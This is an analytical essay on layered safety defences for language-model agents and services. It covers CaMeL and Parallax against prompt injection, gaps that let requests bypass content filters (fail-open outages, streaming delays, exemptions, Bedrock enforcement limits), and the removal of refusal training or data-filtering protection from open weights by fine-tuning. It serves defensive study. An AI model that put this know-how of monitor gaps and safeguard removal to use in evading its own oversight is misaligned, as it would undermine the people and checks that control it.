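1. The planner sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a program that finds the plumber's latest message, extracts the amount, looks up Ana in the user's contacts and sends her the amount.
2. The interpreter fetches the message and tags it as coming from the plumber.
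3. The interpreter gives the message to the quarantined model and asks for the amount. It stores the answer as a tagged variable.
4. The interpreter fetches Ana's address and tags it as coming from the contacts.
5. Before sending, the interpreter consults the policy. Suppose this permits email only to addresses from the user's contacts or from her own request. Ana's address qualifies, so the email goes out.

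Now suppose the plumber's message also contains planted instructions. Only the quarantined model reads them, and it can't call tools. Its answer goes into the variable for the amount and never reaches the planner as an instruction. The planner had also finished the plan before the quarantined model read the message.

Separating the two models would not be enough if the plan took the recipient's address from the message, because the message could contain any address. CaMeL therefore also tags data. The address would carry the plumber's tag, and the policy would block it.

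The quarantined model may still return the wrong amount, and Ana would then receive the wrong number. CaMeL restricts which actions untrusted text can cause, but it cannot ensure that the text is accurate.

The interpreter calls the quarantined model, but it can enforce the security policy even when the model's answer is nonsense. In Parnas's terms, enforcing the policy therefore does not "use" the model, although completing the task does, because it requires a correct answer.

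### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. *ATrust* (2026) proposes a different defence and also tests CaMeL with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model. The table gives percentages, and the averages weight the four groups equally.

| Task group | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
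|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 64.6 | 55.6 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Slack (messaging) | 62.9 | 42.9 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Travel | 50.7 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Workspace | 67.7 | 44.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | 61.5 | 37.0 | 10.8 | 0.2 |

CaMeL stopped almost all attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The trade-off looks reasonable in banking, where attacks often succeeded without a defence and CaMeL lowered task completion by about nine percentage points. It looks terrible in travel, where attacks almost never succeeded even without a defence and CaMeL cut the number of completed tasks by nine tenths.

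One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that tool descriptions had to specify the output format fully for the agents to be reasonably useful. The paper treats writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job, but a test of CaMeL still depends partly on how well the testers documented the tools.

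The difficulty grows when the environment is less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer. Its plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo, because a plan written in advance has to cover the many states the computer might be in. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks, according to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026).

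Later designs suggest that much of this loss is avoidable. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* lets the agent plan in several rounds and did about as well overall on AgentDojo's tasks as an unprotected agent. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) drops the split between planner and executor and relies on a programming language's type system to control the flow of data. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack except one in the travel group. In that case the agent booked the right hotel, but it quoted reviews that contained a planted recommendation, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a success for the attacker.

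Anderson's third requirement is still hard to meet, because the interpreter and its rules have to be correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formally verified interpreter and tests it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a subset of CaMeL's policies. The comparison exposed gaps in CaMeL's defences and showed that some kinds of task can't be done unless the designer relaxes the rules. The new language requires the designer to mark each such exception explicitly.

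### Parallax: separating reasoning from execution

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, assumes that an attacker may control the model completely, and concludes that the part of the agent that reasons should be unable to act and the part that acts should do no reasoning of its own. In Fokou's implementation, the two parts are separate processes on the user's computer. The agent process holds the model's side of the conversation. It has no access to files and can connect only to the model's provider and to the engine process, which holds the tools. The agent can propose a tool call, but only the engine can carry it out.

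At every launch, the agent process attempts several actions that its sandbox should forbid. If any of them succeeds, the system does not start. This directly tests whether the boundary between the layers exists.

Inside the engine, a checker called Shield examines each proposed call in up to four tiers. Fokou tested Shield by sending it 280 harmful tool calls directly, without a model. Preliminary trials with three models had been uninformative because the models refused every harmful request on their own.

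| Tier | How it decides | Attacks blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed rules about the action and its target | 43 | Under 1 ms |
| 1 | Hand-written patterns and a small trained classifier | 163 | 1,947 ms |
| 2 | A separate language model | 73 | 2,089 ms |
| 3 | A person | 1 | Not measured |

In its default configuration, Shield blocked 277 of the 280 attacks (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. At maximum security it blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions (36%). The settings differ on seven types of action, such as writing files and sending email, for which the trained classifier often raised false alarms. The default skips the classifier for these and uses the separate language model instead. That model missed the three attacks because it classified ambiguous actions as harmless.

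These rates probably overstate how well Shield works. Fokou wrote the test cases, ran them to find gaps in the rules, closed the gaps with new rules and 17 new patterns, and reported results on the refined version. The results show that Shield can block these attacks, but it might do worse on unfamiliar ones. The test also included only 50 legitimate actions, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. Because no model took part, the test can't measure how many tasks an agent would complete under Shield, as the AgentDojo figures do for CaMeL.

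The tiers also differ in how well they meet Anderson's requirements. An engineer can read and fully check the fixed rules, but those rules stopped only 43 attacks, about 15%. Fokou groups tiers 0 and 1 together as deterministic and credits them with stopping 73.6%, though tier 1 includes a trained classifier, which is much harder to verify than a list of rules.

A two-second delay per action is noticeable when an agent takes dozens of actions. Fokou attributes most of the classifier's delay to the way the program loads it and expects to cut the delay to less than 50 milliseconds. Ordinary actions that the fixed rules permit are barely delayed. Yuan and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for their checker, which relies on patterns and written policies. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they had also assembled themselves, and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 legitimate calls, all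 of them database queries.

Parallax doesn't cover harmful text, or an agent that persuades its user to do something dangerous by hand. If someone compromises the engine, the whole defence fails, which is the drawback of gathering the trusted parts in one place.

### Can a fixed rule judge context?

Whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user wanted. Deleting a folder may complete the task or destroy files the user needed, and the tool call looks the same in both cases. *Kairos* argues more generally that a monitor that can only allow or refuse must err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through, because it has only approximate information about where the data came from and nobody can spell out the user's intent in advance.

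Fixed rules can take some context into account. CaMeL's tags record where a value came from. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a reference monitor evaluates each proposed action with logical rules that can refer to the user's authenticated identity, the event that prompted the action and what the system has done so far. But a rule can use only facts that someone thought to record, and those rarely include what the user meant.

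Fokou responds by putting learned checks behind the fixed ones. The fixed rules settle the clear cases, and the classifier and the language model judge the rest. If a fixed rule forbids an action, no learned component can permit it, so a mistaken or manipulated language model can do damage only in cases the rules leave open. This seems a good but limited reply, because the fixed rules did not settle most of the attacks in Fokou's own test.

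Shield also reintroduces a dependence on a model at the bottom of the stack. It sits beneath the agent in the protection hierarchy, but its verdict on an ambiguous action is only as good as that of another language model. Multics similarly permitted an inner ring to rely on something further out. CaMeL's interpreter avoids this dependence because its policy holds whatever the quarantined model outputs.

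The designer then has to decide how much information the learned checker should receive. Shield's language model receives only the type and content of the proposed action, not the conversation or the task. This leaves an attacker few ways to influence it, but Fokou attributes 4 of the 18 false alarms at maximum security to the missing context. The checkers in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, receive text the agent wrote, and Codex CLI's also receives the agent's justification. Li and colleagues found that these two checkers blocked the action in every kind of failure they simulated, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and approved almost all harmless actions. They didn't test whether an agent could persuade a checker to approve a harmful one. More context should make a checker more accurate, but it also gives the untrusted model more influence over the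 verdict.

Some designs avoid having to decide immediately whether to allow an action. *Kairos* holds an action's effects in a staging area and checks them before release. It tells the agent about any refusal so that the agent doesn't continue as if the action had succeeded. Parallax saves a copy of a file before overwriting or deleting it, so that the user can restore it later. Neither method can recall an email that has been sent, and for such actions Fokou recommends asking a person first.

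People are a scarce resource, though. Saltzer warned that when too many decisions go through one administrator, users develop habits that bypass the administrator. False alarms have a similar effect because, as Fokou notes, a system that blocks legitimate work gives its users a reason to disable it. The owner of the computer can usually switch the monitor off, even if the model above it cannot.

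## What stops a request from going round the filter?

A filter can block only the requests that pass through it. Complete mediation therefore depends on the routes requests can take, and an engineer can't establish it by testing the filter alone. A request can miss the filter if there is another route to the model, the filter is down when the request arrives, or someone with authority has granted an exemption.

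### Testing the paths

Take a small system with these connections and no others:

- The chat application calls the gateway.
- The gateway calls the filter.
- The filter calls the model and passes the answer back.

We can test for complete mediation by deleting the filter from the list and checking whether any caller can still reach the model. Here none can, so every path from a caller to the model runs through the filter. A computer can run this test quickly even on a large system, because it only has to follow the connections from each caller.

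Suppose that, to measure the model's speed, an engineer opens a test endpoint, an address where the model's server accepts requests directly. Months later, another team builds a tool that summarises customer complaints, finds the gateway slow, and connects the tool to the test endpoint. If someone now deletes the filter from the list, a path remains from the tool to the model.

The filter still flags what it flagged before, the gateway still sends every request it receives to the filter, and users of the chat application are as well protected as before. Each component would pass its own tests, but a caller can now get an unscreened answer.

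The path test is reliable only if the list of connections is accurate, and the engineer who opened the endpoint may not have told anyone. The theorem that Marmsoler and colleagues proved has the same limitation. It is safer to follow Saltzer's principle and allow no connection by default, so that the model's server accepts requests only from the filter. A new application then fails until someone grants it access, and that person can ask about the filter before doing so.

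In many products, the gateway calls the filter and then calls the model directly, so the engineer needs two tests. First, removing the gateway from the system must cut every caller off from the model. Second, every path through the gateway's code that leads to a model call must first call the filter and follow its verdict. A branch added later, for example to retry failed requests, could easily break the second condition.

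Where the rule is enforced also matters. If a company has 200 applications and three models, a rule that every application must call the filter has to be implemented correctly in 200 places, while a rule that the models' servers accept only filtered requests has to be implemented correctly in three.

### How Amazon Bedrock made its filter compulsory

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that lets customers call models from many vendors. Its guardrails were at first optional for each call, so a request that didn't specify a guardrail went to the model without one. A company could tell its developers to use a particular guardrail, but it had to rely on them to do so.

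In March 2025, AWS added a condition to its access-control system, which decides whether a caller may perform an operation. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025), the condition lets an administrator write a rule that permits a model call only if it names a specified guardrail. It covers the ordinary and streaming versions of Bedrock's two ways of calling a model.

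The developer still has to name the guardrail, but if they forget, Bedrock now immediately returns an "access denied" error. This is an improvement because, without the condition, a missing text filter causes no visible fault.

The condition binds only callers whose access rules include it, however. A large company may have hundreds of AWS accounts, each with its own resources and permissions, and its security team had to check the configuration of each one. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), published on 3 April, describes a way to enforce a guardrail centrally:

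1. An administrator creates a guardrail in the company's management account and fixes it as a numbered version, which the other accounts can't modify.
2. The administrator gives the other accounts permission to use it.
3. The administrator writes a policy that names this version and attaches it to the whole organisation, to a group of accounts or to a single account. Accounts lower in the organisation inherit the policy.
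4. Bedrock then applies the guardrail to the prompts and answers of every model call that the policy covers, even if the developer didn't ask for it.

| Arrangement | What happens if a developer leaves out the guardrail | Who has to get the setting right |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail named in each call | The model answers without it | Every developer |
| Access condition (2025) | Bedrock rejects the call | Whoever writes the access rules |
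| Organisation-wide policy (2026) | Bedrock applies the guardrail anyway | The organisation's administrators |

Up to three guardrails can now apply to the same call: one from the organisation, one from the account and one that the developer names. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that Bedrock enforces their union and applies the most restrictive setting where they overlap. A request is therefore blocked if any of the three guardrails blocks it, so a team can add a guardrail to make the organisation's rules stricter for its own application but can't use one to loosen them.

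Blocking every request that any guardrail flags also combines their false alarms. If three guardrails each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block between 1% and 3%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. The customer also pays for each guardrail separately.

Bedrock now enforces strict layering itself for the calls that a policy covers. Those calls can't reach the model without passing through the guardrail, however the application's developers wrote their code.

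### The limits of Bedrock's enforcement

The words "every model call" have several exceptions, most of which AWS documents.

AWS divides its data centres into geographic regions. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, customers need a separate guardrail for each region where they want enforcement. If administrators set up the policy for only one region, it doesn't cover applications that call models in other regions.

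Administrators can exclude models from enforcement. A model that is on both the inclusion and exclusion lists is excluded. Exclusions are useful because guardrails don't support some models, such as embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. According to the January 2026 documentation, from before the general release, calls to such models would produce an error under enforcement. The sample policy in the later documentation excludes two embedding models, but an administrator could exclude a chat model in the same way.

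Bedrock lets callers tag the parts of the input that the guardrail should check, and the administrator decides whether those tags count. The "selective" setting trusts the callers' tags, while the "comprehensive" setting checks everything, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. Comprehensive is the default, and AWS recommends it for administrators who don't want to rely on callers. Under the selective setting, Bedrock does not check an untagged system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

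AWS's sample policies are less strict than its advice. In January 2026, AWS told administrators to ignore callers' tags so that member accounts couldn't use them to bypass the guardrail, but the sample policy directly below this advice honoured the tags. The later sample checks all user messages but uses the selective setting for system prompts. An administrator who copied either sample would get weaker protection than the strictest setting provides.

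Organisation-wide enforcement doesn't support automated reasoning checks, which use formal logic to verify factual claims in an answer. If a guardrail includes these checks, calls fail.

Bedrock also can't enforce guardrails on models that run elsewhere. AWS offers a separate operation that applies a guardrail to any text, including text for or from another vendor's model, but the application has to call it. For these models, the customer again relies on each developer to make that call, unless it withholds the vendors' credentials from developers, as PayPal does.

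A compulsory guardrail can still be weak. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, from spring 2025, announced options to check only inputs or only outputs, and a monitoring mode that reports what a guardrail would have done without acting on it. These are useful for saving time and trying out a guardrail, but the access condition depends only on which guardrail the call names. If the required guardrail checks only inputs, a call can satisfy the condition and still return an unscreened answer.

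AWS advertises that guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. The spring 2025 post gives the same figure as the *accuracy* of detection, which usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, including those on harmless content. It is therefore unclear what the 88% measures. On either reading, the filter can misclassify a request that goes through it.

### When the filter is down

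The path test assumes that the filter is always running. In practice the filter can have an outage, and the system then has to either fail closed, which blocks requests, or fail open, which lets them through unfiltered.

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, fails open. If the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's documentation from November 2025. A 2024 version, *Content filtering*, has the same wording.

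The reply to an unfiltered request carries the ordinary success code, but a separate field contains an error message saying that the contents were not filtered. An application can check for this message and discard the answer, so that the product fails closed even though the underlying service fails open. But every developer has to know about the message and write code to handle it. Before Bedrock had the access condition, its customers depended on their developers in much the same way.

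Suppose the model is available 99.9% of the time and the filter 99.5%, their outages are independent, and 10 million requests arrive evenly over a year.

If the system fails closed, it can answer only when both the model and the filter are up, which is 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995). If it fails open, it can answer whenever the model is up, but about 0.5% of requests (0.999 × 0.005) go unchecked.

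| Outcome | Failing closed | Failing open |
|---|---|---|
| Answered after a check | 9,940,050 | 9,940,050 |
| Answered without a check | 0 | 49,950 |
| Not answered | 59,950 | 10,000 |

The two designs differ only in how they handle the same 49,950 requests. Failing closed raises expected downtime from about 9 hours a year to about 52, which a company selling a service would notice. Failing open keeps downtime at about 9 hours but serves those requests unchecked.

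How much harm unfiltered requests do during an outage depends on who sends them. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and the filter catches 88% of harmful requests when it is running. Over the year, about 50 harmful requests get through because the filter is down, and about 1,190 get through because the running filter misses them. On these numbers, outages account for only 4% of the harmful requests that get through, and the company would gain more from a better filter than from failing closed.

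The calculation assumes that harmful requests arrive at random times, so the average is a reasonable guide to casual misuse but a poor one to deliberate attacks. Someone determined to misuse the model can keep trying until the filter fails, and an outage may last for hours, long enough to repeat a request that the filter would normally block. Unless the service has other limits, the 50,000 unchecked requests could then include a large share of the most dangerous ones.

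The choice should therefore depend on what the filter is for. Failing open seems acceptable for a filter that keeps a shop's chatbot polite, because a short lapse does little harm and customers would rather have an answer. It seems a bad choice for a filter that blocks weapon-making instructions, because even one answer may do too much harm. A stack can fail closed for one component and open for another, as PayPal's does.

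A less obvious drawback of failing closed is that every fault in the filter becomes a fault in the product, which gives engineers a reason to remove the filter. AWS warns that a wrong or malformed guardrail identifier in a Bedrock policy makes all Bedrock calls across the target organisation fail. A typing error can therefore stop every AI product in a company. Failing closed is still the right behaviour for a safety setting, but AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first.

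A company can reduce both unchecked requests and downtime by running a second copy of the filter. If each copy is up 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, both are down only 0.0025% of the time. A fail-open system would then serve about 250 of the 10 million requests unchecked instead of 50,000, and a fail-closed one would be available almost 99.9% of the time. Real copies often share software and networks, so the benefit would be smaller.

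### Text that reaches the user before the verdict

Language models produce text a little at a time, and many products show it to users immediately. An output filter can judge a passage only after the model has written it, so users may see the passage before the filter has checked it.

By default, Azure OpenAI holds streamed text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous mode, which sends the text immediately while the filter checks it in parallel. The filter's result can then arrive up to about 1,000 characters late, or roughly 170 words of English.

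When the mode was new, Microsoft (2023) warned that users might receive harmful passages that the filter would otherwise have caught immediately. It therefore required customers to apply, and approved only trusted ones with certain uses, such as summarisation and writing assistance. All customers can now select the mode without applying.

Asynchronous filtering passes the path test, since all the text goes through the filter, but it fails a stricter test that requires the verdict to come before delivery. The filter can stop the rest of an answer but can't block what the user has already read, so it works more like a monitor.

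The application can remove the text from the screen when the signal arrives. That may be enough for an insult, but it does little about instructions the user has already copied. The delay is more serious for an agent, because a request to delete a file is much shorter than 1,000 characters and the agent's code could carry it out before the filter flags it. An agent's developer should at least hold tool calls until the filter's result arrives, even if ordinary text streams freely.

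Checking in chunks also leaves a smaller gap. Microsoft says the service returns each chunk as it is completed and stops when it detects harmful content. If a passage becomes recognisably harmful only in its third chunk, the user has already received the first two. Only a filter that waits for the whole answer avoids this, but it delays the response.

### Authorised exemptions

Some requests bypass the filter because the provider has agreed to let them. Azure OpenAI's filter sorts content into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Any customer can set it to block low-severity content as well as medium and high, or to block only high. A customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn blocking off altogether.

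An approved customer can turn the filter off or set it to "annotate only", which keeps the filter running and returns its findings with the answer but blocks nothing.

There is a good case for exemptions because filters make mistakes and some legitimate work involves material that looks harmful. In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Rehman (2025) reported that the default filters sometimes blocked or changed customers' phone numbers, with transcripts missing from emails and wrong values in text messages. A Microsoft moderator attributed these problems to the default filters and suggested creating a custom filter, then applying for modified filtering if that didn't help. If the moderator was right, these blocks were errors, because phone numbers don't belong to any of the four harm categories.

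The need is greater in psychiatry. It is reasonable for a filter designed for the general public to flag mentions of suicide, but these are routine in a psychiatrist's dictated notes, so nearly every alarm would be false. Researchers who build safety filters also need examples of a model's harmful outputs.

Exemptions can make the filter safer for everyone else. A provider that refuses all exemptions will face pressure to lower the threshold for all its customers, since that would be the only way to serve the psychiatrist. Users who can't get an exemption may also find their own way round the filter, as RC4000 users did with its kernel, and the provider may never know.

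An exemption can cover more than the provider intended. Azure customers attach filter settings to a deployment, which is a running copy of a model that applications can call. If a hospital turns off the filter for its psychiatry deployment and the hospital's public chatbot can reach the same deployment, the chatbot's users have an unfiltered model. The path test can catch this if the engineer treats the exempt deployment as a separate model and lists everyone who can reach it.

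Anderson's point about exempt programs applies here too, because an application without a filter takes over part of the filter's job. The hospital would have to restrict who can use the application and record what they do with it. The annotate-only setting helps with the records and seems the better choice for most exempt customers, because false alarms no longer interrupt their work but someone can still notice misuse. An exemption should also expire unless renewed, since the reason for it may disappear long before anyone thinks to withdraw it.

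### Who controls the filter in a defence contract?

A large customer may have enough bargaining power to demand a model without filters. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work at the US defence department, which the government now calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

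OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not provide "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. Cleared OpenAI staff also stay involved. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one on a drone).

The cloud-only condition matters most for the path test. OpenAI runs the safety stack in the cloud deployment, so it can place classifiers on the route to the model and update them later. If the department had a copy of the model on its own device, it could create a route that bypasses the classifiers without OpenAI's knowledge.

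OpenAI contrasts this with other AI companies, which it says have reduced or removed their guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It doesn't name these companies or describe what they removed, and it had an interest in the comparison because it had just reached a deal and its competitor Anthropic had not. But the distinction is sound, because a usage policy sets rules for the customer and, unlike a filter, doesn't sit between requests and the model.

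Control over the safety stack doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. OpenAI has full discretion to loosen its filters as well as tighten them, and it did not publish a minimum standard. A classifier also has only the request and the answer to work from, while two of the prohibited uses depend heavily on purpose. A request to match names across two lists could be for a payroll check or a surveillance programme. OpenAI writes that it is confident the prohibited surveillance and weapons uses "cannot happen", based on the contract and existing law as well as the safety stack. Preventing prohibited surveillance, in particular, probably depends largely on the contract and the law.

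### The developer's own use of the model

A company that trains models also uses them internally, and a path test that starts only from customers will miss these uses. In a reinforcement learning run, training software has the model attempt many tasks and adjusts the model's weights based on the results. In an evaluation, testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves. Neither has to go through the gateway that serves customers.

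Developers have sound reasons to leave the product's filters out of training and testing. A filter that blocked some of the model's attempts during training would change what the model learns, and testers need unfiltered answers to judge how dangerous a model is. A monitor that only watches avoids both problems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring of the company's internal traffic, which starts with activation probes and is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates.

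Internal use matters because a model in training may have tools and may run on the company's own network. If it misuses them, it can cause harm before the product has any customers, and a filter on the public gateway could not prevent that harm.

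## What protection is left when the model runs without the layers above it?

The path test helps only someone who controls the routes to the model. A person with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware without a gateway. Layering is meant to let a lower layer run without the ones above it, and the model can run without any of them.

Honest users benefit from being able to run the model without these layers. Developers can test the bare model to see what it would do if every filter failed. Other companies can wrap the same weights in their own filters, as PayPal does with the models on its own cluster. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, adds that users of downloadable models can keep their data private, adapt the model to their task and rely on it not to change, because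 the developer can't alter or withdraw their copy. The developer also can't withdraw those copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Published weights and stolen weights

Weights leave a developer's control when the developer publishes them, which makes the model "open-weight", or when an intruder or an employee steals them.

A developer who publishes weights can prepare the model first, but one who meant to keep them private may have relied on the outer layers and built little protection into the weights. That developer may also not notice a theft. The thief gets a model better than any the public can download, but may well keep it to themselves, whereas anyone with the hardware can run published weights.

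The security of the weights is therefore part of the safety stack, although it handles no requests and rarely appears in diagrams of the stack. In Jackson and Kang's notation, the property "no unscreened answer reaches anyone" needs an arrow to everything that keeps the weights secret, including the storage servers, the backups and the accounts of engineers who can copy files. The cloud-only condition in OpenAI's defence contract also helps prevent the model from being run without the layers above it.

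AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and banning users all require control over access to the model, and that publication ends this control permanently. The safeguards fare as follows once someone else has the weights:

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights spread |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Gateway | Absent unless the new holder adds them |
| Account monitoring and bans | Hosted service | Absent |
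| Updating or withdrawing the model | Developer's servers | No effect on existing copies |
| Refusal training | Weights | Present, but often easy to reverse |
| Removing dangerous text before training | Weights | Present, and harder to reverse |
| Email scanners, security updates | Outside the stack | Unaffected |

### How far behind are open-weight models?

This matters largely because the best open-weight models are only months behind released closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only released models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier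 with private ones.

How far open models lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. For safety, the lag on particular dangerous abilities is more relevant. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 4 to 7 months behind on computer attacks, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models AISI had tested in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, put the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

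Z.ai at first tried to keep a layer of access control around GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Within weeks, Z.ai published the weights, which made the restriction ineffective.

### Refusal training

Developers commonly teach a model to decline harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. This training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the weights keeps the refusals, but anyone who has a copy can also fine-tune it, which could undo them.

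O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer, each a small adjustment of the weights, could consistently undo earlier attempts to make such safeguards hard to remove. They quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who argued that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If so, a refusal resembles a safety layer on top of the model, even though it is stored in the same file as the model's abilities, and removing it leaves those abilities intact.

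Some open-weight models refuse very little. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks from the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI's testers easily got past the occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

### Deep Ignorance

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens of text.

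They filtered the training text in up to two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a list associated with biological threats. Documents with fewer than two such terms, about 92% of the main training set, went straight through.
2. A small trained classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted topics.

One model was trained on unfiltered text. The "strong filter" model was trained without any of the documents that the list flagged, which made up 8.4% of the main set, and its filtering didn't use the classifier. For a "weak filter" model, the classifier was used only for the last 50 billion tokens. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

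The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original question set, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

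The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't bring back the filtered-out knowledge, but it quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material.

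This is the strongest result for any safeguard in the bottom layer, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms. They suggest that good data would be the real obstacle, since the question set and its accompanying documents reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. But once one group has paid for the data and retrained an open-weight model, it can publish that model, and nobody else has to pay again.

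They also admit that a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. In an open-book test, where the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped here, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An agent with a search tool can find its own passages, so filtering helps most with knowledge that is hard to find. (Where a search would turn up the answer, the model adds less to what a person could do alone.)

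O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can be useful for a hosted model. A provider could keep the dual-use material in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Because the knowledge then sits in a layer above the model, someone who strips away the upper layers gets a less able model, as with Parnas's subsets.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training text works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of it, but fails for general tendencies such as producing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests. Earlier studies had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate.

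### Later work on filtering

The studies that followed mostly used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model apparently doesn't need to know a subject well to decline to discuss it.

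In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at medicine. Every 50 training steps, they took one step to increase its errors on those documents. The resulting model, with about one billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone.

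That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. The figure isn't comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because that paper scored answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text. A model can get better at predicting a subject's text before it can answer questions about it.

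Filtering also deprives legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, of useful knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained networks with a separate small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Switching off a module removed most of the model's ability in that subject, and the remaining network resisted a modest amount of fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered text. A developer could therefore publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted users on its own servers. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and expect that an attacker with much more data would recover part of the ability.

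Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, doubt that filtering gives much resistance at all. Different sets of weights can describe the same model, giving identical answers to every prompt, yet fine-tuning may change one set much faster than another. The researchers rewrote the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* in this way, which needed no training or data, and then fine-tuned it for 293 steps:

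| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |

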